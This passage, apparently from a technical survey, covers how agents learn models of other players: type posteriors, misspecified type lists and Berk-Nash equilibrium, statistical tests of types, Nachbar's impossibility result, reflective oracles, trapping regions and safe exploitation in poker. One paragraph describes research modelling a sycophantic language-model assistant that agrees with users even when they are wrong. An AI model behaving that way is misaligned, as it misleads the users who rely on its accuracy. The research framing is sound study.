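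$$\Pr(\theta_2,\theta_3\mid H)\propto P(\theta_2,\theta_3)\sum_{\tau}\pi_2(b_{2,\tau}\mid H_\tau,\theta_2)\,\pi_3(b_{3,\tau}\mid H_\tau,\theta_3).$$

The correlated posterior multiplies within each round before adding up the rounds, so a combination gets credit only when both predictions were right at the same time. The beliefs then approach 0.5 for each of the two real combinations and zero for the others. This posterior could also learn that two drivers hurry for the same train, under the same conditions on overlap and randomness as the sum posterior. But the number of combinations grows quickly. With ten types for each of five players, the sum posterior tracks 50 scores and the correlated posterior tracks 100,000.

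Albrecht and colleagues compared ten ways of setting the prior on a benchmark of 78 two-player games and found that the choice could significantly change long-run payoffs. This happened even though the list always contained the true type and HBA often identified it within three to five rounds. Different priors led to different opening moves, and the other player adapted to them, which changed the rest of the game.

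*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes the prior over partners as "often neglected" and proposes a worst-case approach. If the aim is expected payoff, this amounts to planning for the worst type on the list. That protects against a wrong prior but not against a type missing from the list.

### Confident error from an incomplete list

All these convergence results require the true type to be on the list. Suppose instead that the other player picks A 60 per cent of the time, independently each round, and the list contains only two types, one that picks A 90 per cent of the time and one that picks it 40 per cent of the time, with equal priors. The agent uses the product posterior and earns 1 whenever it matches the other player's action.

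Each time the player picks A, the odds in favour of the 40 per cent type are multiplied by 0.4/0.9, or 4/9. Each B multiplies them by 0.6/0.1, or 6. In 20 typical rounds the player picks A 12 times and B 8 times, so the odds become

$$\left(\tfrac{4}{9}\right)^{12}\times 6^{8}\approx 100.$$

The agent is now about 99 per cent sure that it faces a player who prefers B. It picks B every time and expects to succeed in 60 per cent of rounds. It actually succeeds in 40 per cent, whereas always picking A would have succeeded in 60 per cent.

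The agent would have done better without learning. At the start, the average of the two types gives A a probability of 65 per cent, so the agent picks A. After 20 rounds it picks B unless the other player has chosen A at least 14 times, which happens only about a quarter of the time. As the evidence accumulates, the agent becomes almost certain to make the wrong choice. Its payoff of 0.4 is below its security value, since it could guarantee an average of 0.5 by choosing at random. Updating beliefs about types does not guarantee a minimum payoff of the kind that Powers and Shoham require.

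The same result follows from Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts data from another. If A really has probability p and a type gives it probability r, the divergence is

$$K(p,r)=p\ln\frac{p}{r}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}.$$

This is the average amount per round by which the type's log-probability for the observed action falls short of the true one. When the agent compares two types, the true probabilities cancel, so the logarithm of the odds changes on average by the difference between their divergences:

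$$K(0.6,\,0.9)-K(0.6,\,0.4)\approx 0.311-0.081=0.230.$$

After twenty rounds, the odds are e<sup>4.6</sup>, or about 100 to 1. After sixty typical rounds, they are about a million to one. The odds grow exponentially even though both types are wrong, because the odds depend only on which type is less wrong.

A type that predicts less accurately can lead to a better decision. If the agent had believed in the 90 per cent type, which fits the data worse, it would have picked A and earned the highest available payoff. With these two types, beliefs settle on the 40 per cent type whenever the player's real rate of choosing A is below about 69 per cent. The agent therefore chooses the wrong action whenever that rate is between 50 and 69 per cent.

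### Berk-Nash equilibrium

The statistician Robert Berk studied in 1966 what happens to a posterior when every candidate model is wrong. In general, it concentrates on the models with the smallest divergence from the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend this result to players whose own actions affect the data they see. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player meets two conditions:

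- its policy is optimal given its beliefs;
- its beliefs give positive probability only to those of its candidate models that best fit what happens when everyone follows these policies.

A Nash equilibrium has the same first condition but requires the beliefs to be correct. In the matching example, an agent that always picks B while certain that it faces the 40 per cent type meets both conditions of a Berk-Nash equilibrium, because B is the best choice given its beliefs and no type on its list fits the data better. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players update by Bayes' rule, maximise their current payoff and believe that their environment is stable, then any behaviour they settle into is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

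In some cases experimenting does not help. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. On average, customers buy 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, for revenues of 68 and 20. The seller assumes that sales fall linearly with price, by between 3 and 3.5 units for each increase of 1 in the price, when the real figure is 4. The seller also assumes that sales at a price of zero would be between 33 and 40.

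If the seller always charged 2, the best-fitting line would correctly predict sales of 34, for a revenue of 68. But it would also predict sales of 10 at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the seller would raise the price. If the seller always charged 10, the best-fitting lines would predict a revenue of at least 53 from charging 2, and the seller would lower the price. The only equilibrium is to charge 10 in one period out of 36. The seller never learns to stop trying the high price, which earns less than a third as much as the low one, because no line that the seller considers possible fits the sales at both prices.

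Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply a related concept to language models that covers both behaviour that settles and behaviour that cycles. They model a sycophantic assistant, which agrees with users even when they are wrong, as an agent that cannot distinguish approval from accuracy. They propose changing what such an agent can believe instead of only changing its rewards. The matching example supports this idea, since multiplying the reward for each match by ten would not change the agent's choice, but adding a suitable type would. Xu and colleagues report that the behaviour of six families of models fits their predictions. This evidence is indirect, because other internal processes could produce the same behaviour.

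### When an inaccurate list is good enough

A wrong type does no harm if it leads to the right decisions. Suppose the designer adds "A 65 per cent" to the list. This type is also wrong, but its divergence from the truth is only about 0.005, so beliefs settle on it and the agent picks A. Similarly, if a car's model assumes that a driver forces through 5 per cent of the time when the real figure is 2 per cent, the car still crosses, as it should.

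Albrecht and Ramamoorthy study how wrong a list can be when the agent gets a payoff only for completing a task. They compare two processes that differ only in how HBA gets its information about types. In the ideal process, HBA always knows every player's current and future types. In the user process, it relies on the designer's list and a posterior.

The most serious failure occurs when the list is critical, meaning that the agent can enter a set of states that it never leaves, even though in each of them some action could lead to completing the task, both in fact and according to the agent's beliefs. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy give an example of a list that is inaccurate but not critical. The other player alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the task is to choose the same side as that player once. The list contains one type that always goes right and another that repeats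 left, right, right. Each type is wrong about half the time, but both correctly have the player going right on the second move, so the agent completes the task then if it failed on the first.

Now suppose the only type on the list alternates but starts with right. The agent then picks the wrong side every time, expecting each time to succeed. Strictly speaking, the first observation has probability zero under this type, so the posterior is undefined. Giving the type a small error rate would make the posterior defined, but the agent would still put all its belief in the only type it has.

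Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove four guarantees, each stronger than the one before. All four assume that the agent with the list starts from the same position as the ideal agent.

| If the ideal agent... | then the agent with the list... | provided that |
|---|---|---|
| may complete the task | may complete it too | the list is not critical, and the agent takes only actions that could really lead to completion |
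| is certain to complete the task | is certain to complete it too | the list is not critical, and the agent moves only to states that the ideal agent might move to from the same history |
| completes the task with at least probability p | does so with at least the same probability | the list is not critical, and the agent takes only actions that the ideal agent might take |
| completes the task within t steps with at least probability p | does so for the same t and p | a probabilistic bisimulation exists between the two processes |

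The third guarantee is exact only if the agent does not discount the future. An agent that discounts may prefer a quicker route with a lower chance of success, and then both agents' probabilities are guaranteed only to lie within the same range.

A probabilistic bisimulation groups states so that the two processes behave alike at the level of groups. Both processes start in the same group, no group mixes states where the task is complete with states where it is not, and from any group both processes have the same probability of moving to each of the other groups. The proof sums the probabilities of all paths through the groups that complete the task in t steps. These paths and their probabilities are the same for both processes, so both are equally likely to complete the task in t steps.

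The two agents do not have to take the same actions or hold the same beliefs. With the first list in the left-right example, the ideal agent can complete the task on the first move. If the prior favours the player who always goes right, an agent trying to finish quickly picks right first and needs two moves. It is certain to complete the task, so it meets the weaker second guarantee, but it is too slow to meet the fourth.

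Designers can check for a bisimulation with efficient algorithms from formal verification. However, they need the true types to construct the ideal process, and if they knew those, they could put them on the list. The check is more useful for testing a list against players the designer suspects might turn up. It also concerns only whether the agent completes its task, so two states can belong to the same group even if the car has had a collision in one and not in the other. A stricter grouping that separates such states would also make the probability of a collision equal in both processes.

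A more practical precaution is to include a type that learns. If one type on the list predicts A at the rate observed so far, its prediction will approach 60 per cent in the matching example, and beliefs will shift towards that type. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy note that a list eventually stops being critical if it includes a model that is guaranteed to learn the correct behaviour. That guarantee requires further assumptions. For instance, a type that tracks only the rate of A would never learn that a player strictly alternates.

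### Testing whether a type is true

A posterior ranks the types on a list, but its probabilities add up to 1 even if every type is badly wrong. Albrecht and colleagues therefore write that beliefs are "no measure of truth". An agent needs a different calculation to check whether it should trust its list.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, propose a statistical test that runs during the interaction. It asks whether a given type could plausibly have produced the actions that the agent has observed:

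1. After each round, the agent records the other player's real action and samples an artificial one from the type, given the same history.
2. It scores how well the real actions fit the type's predictions, scores the artificial actions in the same way, and averages the difference over time.
3. It samples many more sequences of artificial actions to learn how large this difference tends to be when the type is true.
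4. It rejects the type if the real difference would be very unusual.

The experiments use three scores. The first is the probability the type assigns to the observed action divided by the probability of the type's most likely action, averaged over rounds. For the 40 per cent type, an A scores 2/3 and a B scores 1, so a player who picks A too often gets a low average. The second score compares the probability of the observed action with that of an action drawn at random from the type. The third measures the overlap between the player's observed action frequencies and those the type predicts. If the player picks A 60 per cent of the time, the overlap with the 40 per cent type is 0.8, while the overlap with a true type would approach 1.

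Combining scores helps because each one can miss some errors. In the left-right example, the type that alternates in the wrong order gets a perfect third score after any even number of rounds, because it predicts left and right equally often. The first score reveals the error in the first round, because the player never does what the type predicts.

The average difference approaches a normal distribution but can be lopsided early on, so the agent fits a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve with an extra parameter for asymmetry. It then divides the curve's height at the real difference by its height at the peak, and rejects the type if the result is below 0.01. This is stricter than the usual 1 per cent test, because a normal curve falls to a hundredth of its peak about three standard deviations from the centre, and a true type would be that far out only about once in 400 checks. But an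 agent that checks after every round has many chances to raise a false alarm. Confidence sequences, which researchers have used in poker, are designed to stay valid under repeated checks.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on players who chose their actions from a different random distribution each round, whatever the agent did. For each setting, they ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds, half with the correct type and half with a wrong one, and measured how often the test gave the right answer. With suitable scores, its accuracy was often close to 100 per cent, even when the players had 20 actions. Fifty artificial sequences were enough, and each check took less than 10 milliseconds. The third score did very poorly on its own, because in the long run all these players choose each action about equally often.

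The agent can also test the whole list at once. Albrecht and colleagues note that a set of types, together with the agent's current beliefs about them, is equivalent to a single type whose action probabilities are the average of the types' probabilities, weighted by those beliefs. If the agent keeps rejecting this combined prediction, it can form new hypotheses or fall back on its maximin policy. In the matching example, the fallback would raise the agent's average from 0.4 to 0.5, which is still below the 0.6 available.

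### Weak evidence and unseen situations

An agent can become confident in a type long before any test could reject it. After 20 typical rounds of the matching example, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the 40 per cent type. But a real 40 per cent player has about a 6 per cent chance of picking A at least 12 times in 20 rounds, so a test at the 1 per cent level would not reject the type. After 100 rounds with 60 A's, the posterior odds in favour of the type are about ten billion to one, but the same test now rejects it, since a real 40 per cent player has less than a one in 10,000 chance of picking A that often.

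Designers could shorten this delay by making the test reject types more readily, but it would then reject more true ones as well.

More data does not always help, because the test can use only the situations that arise. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found this when they repeated their experiments with players who adapt to the agent by following decision trees, neural networks, or rules for leading, following and punishing. The test was generally good at accepting correct types but had mixed success at rejecting wrong ones. A decision tree responds to the agent's recent actions, so an agent that uses only some sequences of actions sees only some of the tree's branches. If a wrong type differs from the real player only in the other branches, more data from the same behaviour will not reveal the difference.

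When the agent acted randomly instead, accuracy improved significantly, especially for decision trees. It stayed relatively low for neural networks, partly because some of the networks were so similar that telling them apart would have required much more evidence.

Acting randomly to test a hypothesis can also do lasting harm. Until the agent defects, a player who follows grim trigger looks the same as one who always cooperates. A defection made as a test causes the grim trigger player to stop cooperating for good.

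## Whether the assumption can cover players who are also learning

In many settings, all the other players are learning at the same time as the agent, and what they learn depends partly on what the agent does. A policy assumption can still cover them, because a learner follows a single policy even as its behaviour changes. Its starting beliefs, how it updates them and how it chooses actions together determine its action probabilities after every history. But this policy depends on what the learner assumes about the agent, so a designer has to consider the agent's assumption about the learner and the learner's assumption about the agent together.

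### The grain of truth

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found conditions under which Bayesian players who start out ignorant of one another's policies learn to predict each other. The main condition is a grain of truth: each player's prior must give positive probability to what the others really do. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate the theorem, which has these premises:

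- The players repeat the same game forever, discount future payoffs and see one another's actions.
- Each player knows its own payoffs, but not necessarily anyone else's.
- Each player has a prior over the others' policies, treats those policies as independent of one another, and updates by Bayes' rule.
- Each player follows a policy that is optimal over the whole future, given its beliefs.
- Any event with positive probability under the real policies also has positive probability under each player's beliefs. A grain of truth ensures this.

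Under these premises, each player's forecasts of future play converge to the truth with probability 1. Play also comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching policy.

A short calculation shows why the forecasts improve. Suppose a player's prior gives weight w to the policies that the others really follow. Its beliefs then give every sequence of actions at least w times the true probability. If K<sub>t</sub> is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted action probabilities in round t, it follows that

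$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[K_t]\le \ln\frac{1}{w},$$

however long the game lasts. With w = 0.001, the limit is 6.9. A round in which the forecast is wrong by 0.1 or more in total variation distance adds at least 0.02 to the sum, so on average there can be no more than about 345 such rounds. With a weight of one in a million, there can be about twice as many.

The forecasts become accurate only for the path that play takes, so a player may stay wrong about what the others would have done after a different history. An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome, such as permanent mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

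Kalai and Lehrer gave a simple example of beliefs that meet the condition. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round or the first defection, whichever comes sooner, and then defect forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the possible rounds, it has a best response of the same form, cooperating until the other's defection seems close enough and then defecting first. Each player therefore does something the other considered possible. But this class of strategies is tiny and excludes even Tit-for-Tat.

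### Best responses that leave the class

Putting every possible policy into the prior does not work, as Nachbar (1996) explains in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. For any rule that forecasts whether an opponent will go left or right, there is a policy that goes left whenever the rule gives left a probability of at most one half, and right otherwise. Against this opponent, the forecast is wrong by at least 0.5 in every round.

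The designer therefore has to choose a smaller class, and the players' best responses may fall outside it. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, describes two players who are each certain that the other is stationary, but do not know how often the other takes each action. Each estimates these frequencies from past play and best-responds to the estimate. Because the estimates change with the history, neither player is stationary, and each is wrong to assume that the other is.

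A larger class of policies can have the same problem. If each player is sure that the other remembers at most five rounds, each will want to estimate the other's reactions from the whole history, which takes a longer memory than the other thinks possible.

### Nachbar's impossibility result

Nachbar proved that many natural classes have this problem. The result covers two-player repeated games in which neither player has a weakly dominant policy, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. It holds however much the players value the future in some of these games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, but requires the players to be impatient in others.

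Suppose each player anticipates a certain set of policies from the other. Nachbar asks whether the two sets can meet all of these conditions:

- **Learnability:** if both players follow anticipated policies, each learns to predict the other's play.
- **Neutrality:** the sets do not favour particular outcomes. They do not depend on the payoffs, and the same criteria apply to both players. If a policy is in a set, so are trivial variants of it, such as one that swaps two actions.
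- **Purity:** for every randomising policy in a set, the set also contains one that never randomises and always takes an action that the first might have taken.
- **Consistency:** each player has a best response that the other anticipates.

Nachbar treats purity as part of neutrality, but separating them is useful because some later work gives up only purity. Limits on complexity usually produce sets that are both neutral and pure, such as all policies with a five-round memory or all policies that a finite program can carry out.

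No beliefs can satisfy all four conditions for both players. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the sides agree and loses 1 if they differ, and either player can guarantee an average of 0 by tossing the coin. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the matcher follows an anticipated policy *s* that never randomises.
2. By neutrality, the matcher anticipates an opponent who works out what *s* will do and shows the other side. Nachbar calls this policy the "evil twin" of *s*.
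3. If the matcher meets the evil twin, it loses every round. By learnability, it comes to expect this.
4. A player who expects to lose every round would do better by tossing the coin, so *s* is not a best response to the matcher's beliefs.
5. If a randomising policy is a best response, so is every non-randomising policy that it might turn out to follow. By purity, at least one of these is in the set, and the previous steps have already ruled it out.
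6. The matcher therefore has no best response that the opponent anticipates, so consistency fails.

Nachbar (1997) concludes that if beliefs are neutral and the players optimise, each will choose a policy that "his opponent was certain would not be played". Nachbar (2005) extends the result to a weaker diversity condition. The result also holds when players randomise and only approximately optimise.

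Nachbar claims "only that failure cannot be ruled out", not that learning must fail. Players who are already in a Nash equilibrium both optimise and predict correctly. But a designer who wants players to reach equilibrium by learning has to build some of that equilibrium into their priors.

### Reflective oracles

A natural class to try is all policies that a computer can carry out, but two programs that choose their best responses by simulating each other never finish, because the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on. In 2016 Jan Leike and co-authors proposed a solution based on reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein and colleagues had introduced in 2015.

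A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A program can ask whether another program will output heads with probability above p. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is higher than p and no if it is lower, and it may answer at random if the two are equal. Suppose a program asks whether its own probability of outputting heads is above one half, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs heads with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

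Wyeth and colleagues prove that the policies a program can carry out with such an oracle include all computable policies and a best response to any reasonable prior over the class. The class therefore satisfies consistency. It also satisfies learnability and neutrality, but not purity. To show that purity fails, they number all the programs and construct a policy that, in round t, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for program t. Every non-randomising policy in the class must then, in at least one round, take an action that the constructed policy would never take.

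When players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In repeated matching pennies, for example, players who care little about the future end up showing heads about half the time, even without instructions to randomise.

Wyeth and colleagues also cover players who do not know the game, or even that other players exist. A Bayesian player might never learn enough in this setting, because it may believe that exploring is too dangerous. They use Thompson sampling instead, in which a player draws one possible environment according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In any computable game, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best response then tends to 1. This result depends on the extra exploration, but it does not limit the harm that exploration can do. For example, a car might draw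 an environment in which other drivers always yield, and cross an intersection expecting them to.

The oracle is not computable, though some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer. No one can tell how close the current guess is, so a designer who needs the answer to within 1 per cent would not know when to stop the program.

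All players must also share the same oracle. Some questions have more than one consistent answer, and players whose oracles answer them differently may follow policies outside each other's classes. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. In practice, requiring a shared oracle replaces one assumption about the other players with another that is harder to check.

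The result also depends on exact ties between the values of actions. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that adding a tiny random amount to each payoff in a game like matching pennies almost always destroys the indifference that makes randomising optimal. The players then stop randomising, and if they could predict each other, one would exploit the other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to payoffs, and that the oracle can adjust beliefs until the two actions have exactly equal value. This answers the mathematical objection, but real agents with approximate beliefs cannot rely on exact ties.

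### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses reflective oracles, but its agents predict their own actions as well as those of the other players. In Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, each player knows its own policy and predicts only the others. Each hypothesis an embedded agent holds describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, the other players and how they all learn.

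This lets the agent treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs used earlier. If an agent believes the other will make the same choice with probability s, it expects 3s from cooperating and 5 − 4s from defecting, so it cooperates if s is above 5/7 (about 0.71). A conventional player would defect whatever the value of s, because its choice cannot cause the other's.

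If the grain of truth condition holds, these agents approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are related to those of the others. To meet the condition, Meulemans and colleagues use a prior that covers all computable universes and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. A universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with dissimilar agents, so the prior also gives more weight to universes with similar agents.

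The construction avoids Nachbar's result by using an oracle class, as Wyeth and colleagues do, and it no longer aims at an ordinary Nash equilibrium. It has the same computability limitation as their approach, and its prior cannot be computed exactly. The agent can also be wrong about how similar another player is to it. If it cooperates with a player who always defects, it earns 0, although it could have guaranteed itself 1. With repeated play, the agent would correct its forecast of what the other player will do.

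### A short menu for language models

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) asks whether language models can reach an equilibrium without special training. Kang argues that they do not reliably maximise expected payoff, and instead treats them as samplers. In each round, an agent draws one hypothesis about the other players according to its current beliefs and plays a best response to that hypothesis. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent's expected payoff is below the maximum possible under its beliefs by at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. For an agent that gives one hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the loss is at most 0.18, and this bound shrinks as the agent becomes more certain.

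The result for these samplers assumes that each agent's prior covers a finite set of policies, including the one the other players actually follow, and that observed play eventually rules out every policy in the set that would call for a different response. The agents' policies may have limited memory. Under these conditions, play almost surely comes within any chosen ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

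Kang avoids Nachbar's result by requiring less than full learnability and by excluding some games. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that players need to learn to predict only optimal play, rather than every anticipated policy, and that this is possible in many games, including coordination games. Kang includes only games in which at least one player can commit to a single action and still earn at least its minimax payoff once the others best-respond. Matching pennies does not meet this condition, because whoever commits to heads or tails loses. The junction does if the other driver would rather yield than collide.

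Unlike the oracle constructions, this method can run on an ordinary computer. But the theorem assumes that the menu contains the other player's policy, and it gives no way to build such a menu. If the other player is also a sampler, its policy includes every change of plan caused by its own draws. A menu of simple rules such as "cooperate, but punish a defection for three rounds" would normally not contain that policy.

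Kang tested the method with pairs of identical agents built on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five games that included the prisoner's dilemma and a contest over sales promotions. Kang ran each game 20 times, for at least 200 rounds per run, and compared the sampling method with two alternatives. One was the plain model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the other was a version that predicts the opponent's next move and then responds.

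By rounds 190 to 200, nearly all the agents were playing actions consistent with some equilibrium, except the plain model, which scored 0 per cent in a game about selling goods of uncertain quality. In a harder test, each agent received a prompt describing a particular cooperative pattern, with an instruction to expect the other agent to follow it. The sampling agents followed the pattern at least 99.5 per cent of the time, while the other two methods scored zero in every game. When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations, the sampling agents' scores fell to between 73 and 79 per cent, and no other method exceeded 15 per cent.

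These differences are large, but the prompt already supplied much of the grain of truth. Kang says the harder test shows whether agents can carry out a pattern once they have favourable beliefs. Every agent also played a copy of itself, so the experiments do not show what happens when an opponent follows a policy not on the menu.

### Partial models

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning developed by AI alignment researchers, places weaker requirements on the prior. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe some features of the other players and leave the rest open. The Alignment Forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* presents infra-Bayesianism as a possible solution to the grain of truth problem because it allows such partial models.

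For example, the matcher in matching pennies might assume only that the opponent shows heads at least 70 per cent of the time in even-numbered rounds, whatever has happened before. The matcher can show heads in those rounds, for an average payoff of at least 0.4, and choose by coin toss in the others. This guarantees an average of at least 0.2 a round, even if the opponent's behaviour in odd-numbered rounds is too complicated for any program to predict. The approach does not satisfy learnability in Nachbar's sense, since the matcher never learns to predict half of the opponent's moves. It also does not guarantee that play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

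Each hypothesis works like an allowed set, and its guarantee fails in the same way if the opponent falls outside that set. An opponent who notices the matcher's habit can show tails in every even-numbered round. The matcher then loses 0.5 a round on average and does worse than if it had assumed nothing.

The agent can limit the damage by also considering the hypothesis that the opponent may do anything. That hypothesis is always true, and acting on it guarantees the agent its security value. Under the 70 per cent hypothesis, ten tails in a row in even-numbered rounds would have a probability of at most six in a million, so the matcher could reject that hypothesis after losing about ten points and go back to tossing the coin.

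### Trapping regions

A designer who knows how the other players learn may not need to predict where their learning will lead. Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023), in *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, represent all the players' current policies as a single point x, which moves at each step according to

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\gamma F(x_t).$$

A trapping region is a bounded region from which every learning step leads to a point in its interior, so learning that starts inside never leaves. If the players' combined learning rule F is continuous and their step size γ is small enough, the designer needs to check only the boundary, because learning cannot leave the region without first coming close to it. For a box-shaped region, F must push inwards on every face.

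One of their examples has two players who control the numbers ψ and θ and use gradient descent to reduce the losses ψ⁴ + εψθ and θ⁴ − εψθ. Here ε is a small positive number that sets how strongly the players affect each other. Unless they start at the equilibrium (0, 0), they never reach it and end up going round in a cycle. They still cannot leave the square on which both numbers lie between −√ε and √ε, provided that they start inside it and take small enough steps. On the side where ψ = √ε, for example, the learning rule changes ψ in proportion to

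$$-4\psi^3-\varepsilon\theta\le -4\varepsilon^{3/2}+\varepsilon^{3/2}=-3\varepsilon^{3/2},$$

which always points inwards. The other three sides work the same way.

When the designer has a formula for F and a limit on how fast it can change, an algorithm can check the boundary rigorously. It tests the centre of each face and keeps dividing the face until the tests cover every point. Rounding errors can still make the answer wrong. Czechowski and Oliehoek report that the square from −0.1 to 0.1 passes the check at ε = 0.04, with a largest permitted step of 10<sup>−17</sup>. But at that ε the inward push on each side falls to exactly zero at one end, so the square is not a trapping region.

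If there is no formula, the designer can only sample points on the boundary. Czechowski and Oliehoek did this for a simulated network of four junctions whose traffic lights learn to reduce waiting times. Each light divides a 60-second cycle between two directions, and the aim was to always give each direction at least 20 seconds of green. They tested 125 points on each of the region's eight faces, and all passed. The tests took about half an hour on 32 processors, while simulating 500 learning steps took about eight hours. Sampling proves that the region is safe only if F cannot change too quickly between the points, and they had no limit on how quickly it changes in the traffic simulator. The number of points also grows quickly with the number of players, from 1,000 for four lights to about 39 million for ten on the same grid.

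The method needs no prior over policies and no convergence to equilibrium, so Nachbar's result does not apply to it. It assumes a learning rule for the players instead. An error in that rule does no harm if it is smaller than the inward push at the boundary. In the two-player example with ε = 0.04, the push is at least 0.024 on the square from −0.2 to 0.2. The players therefore stay inside the square if their real rule is always within 0.02 of the assumed one and their steps are small enough.

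A larger error can remove the guarantee altogether. If an engineer replaces the software in one traffic light, or sets it to learn in much bigger steps, that light could cut one direction's green time below 20 seconds. It could also change the waiting times at neighbouring junctions enough to push their lights out of the region, even though they still follow the assumed rule. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest that a road authority could approve the learning algorithms of automated road users before deployment. The authority would have to repeat the check whenever an algorithm changed, and it would have no similar way to approve how human drivers learn.

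## Acting on a model that is only partly trusted

Trapping regions require the designer to know how the other players learn. More often, the designer has only a record of a player's past behavior. A model fitted to that record can be useful but still wrong in places, because the record has gaps or the player has since changed. Much of the research on this problem uses poker, where the loss from relying on a wrong model can be measured in chips.

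### Best responses to recorded play

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, modelled seven programs that play heads-up limit Texas Hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They typically recorded 5 million hands of a program playing an opponent that called or raised at random, and counted how often the program took each action in each situation. Where they had no record, they assumed the program would call. The full game has nearly 10<sup>18</sup> states, so they treated similar hands as identical, which reduced the number to about 6.5 billion. They then computed a best response to each model in this smaller game.

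Winnings here are in millibets, or thousandths of a small bet. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets a hand. The best response to a program called A60 won 2,170 a hand against A60, but lost 701 to a similar program, A80, and 620 to a program that plays close to a Nash equilibrium. Over all eight opponents, including A60, it lost an average of 142 a hand.

The best responses to the other six programs had the same problem, and all of them lost to A60, a weak program. Two of the programs came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run, yet the best response to one won 30 per cent less against the other than that program's own best response did. The near-equilibrium program did not lose to any program, but it won only 93 a hand from A60.

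### Limiting the worst case

A designer who wants something between these extremes can set a limit on exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is how far the worst opponent can push a policy below the game's value v, which is also the agent's security value:

$$\mathrm{ex}(\pi)=v-\min_{\sigma}U(\pi,\sigma).$$

A policy is ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. An ε-safe best response is the ε-safe policy that earns the most against the model. Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling proposed this idea in 2004, but their method needed too much computation for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors.

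Rock-paper-scissors shows why the idea is useful. Suppose a model predicts that the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper gains an average of 0.25 a round if the model is right, but loses 1 a round to an opponent who always plays scissors. The agent could hedge by playing paper with probability 1/3 and otherwise choosing among all three moves at random. This reduces its exploitability from 1 to 0.33, but also reduces its gain from 0.25 to 0.083. Playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock the rest gains 0.167 with the same exploitability of 0.33.

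Johanson and colleagues find such policies by solving a modified game. Before each hand, a coin flip hidden from the agent determines whether the opponent must follow the model, with probability p, or may play as it likes. The agent's policy in an equilibrium of this game is called a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium policy when p = 0 and a best response to the model when p = 1. A designer whose agent will face a new version of a familiar program might expect 75 per cent of hands to go as before, and so set p to 0.75. In the rock-paper-scissors example, this value gives exactly the mixture of two-thirds paper and one-third rock.

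A theorem connects the two ideas: every restricted Nash response with p above 0 is also an ε-safe best response, where ε is its own exploitability. If m is the model, the free opponent does as much damage as it can, so the agent's expected payoff in the modified game is

$$p\,U(\pi,m)+(1-p)\big(v-\mathrm{ex}(\pi)\big).$$

The restricted response maximises this sum, so no other policy can earn more against the model without being more exploitable. Such a policy would have a larger first term and a second term at least as large, and so a larger sum. The designer can therefore solve the modified game for several values of p and choose a solution with acceptable exploitability, instead of searching through all ε-safe policies. Each solution took less than a day to compute on one processor.

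Johanson and colleagues plotted winnings against exploitability and found strongly concave curves, so accepting a little exploitability brought most of the available gain. Similarly, in the rock-paper-scissors example, accepting one-third of the exploitability brings two-thirds of the gain. The trade-off is less favourable in matching pennies, where increasing the possible gain increases the possible loss by the same amount. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that, in this game, a policy that comes within 1 − λ of the best possible payoff when its prediction is right must fall at least 1 + λ short in the worst case when the prediction is wrong.

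For their poker tournament, Johanson and colleagues chose p so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 millibets a hand in the smaller game. The results for A60 were as follows, in millibets a hand:

| | Against A60 | Against A80 | Against the near-equilibrium program | Average over eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −620 | −142 |
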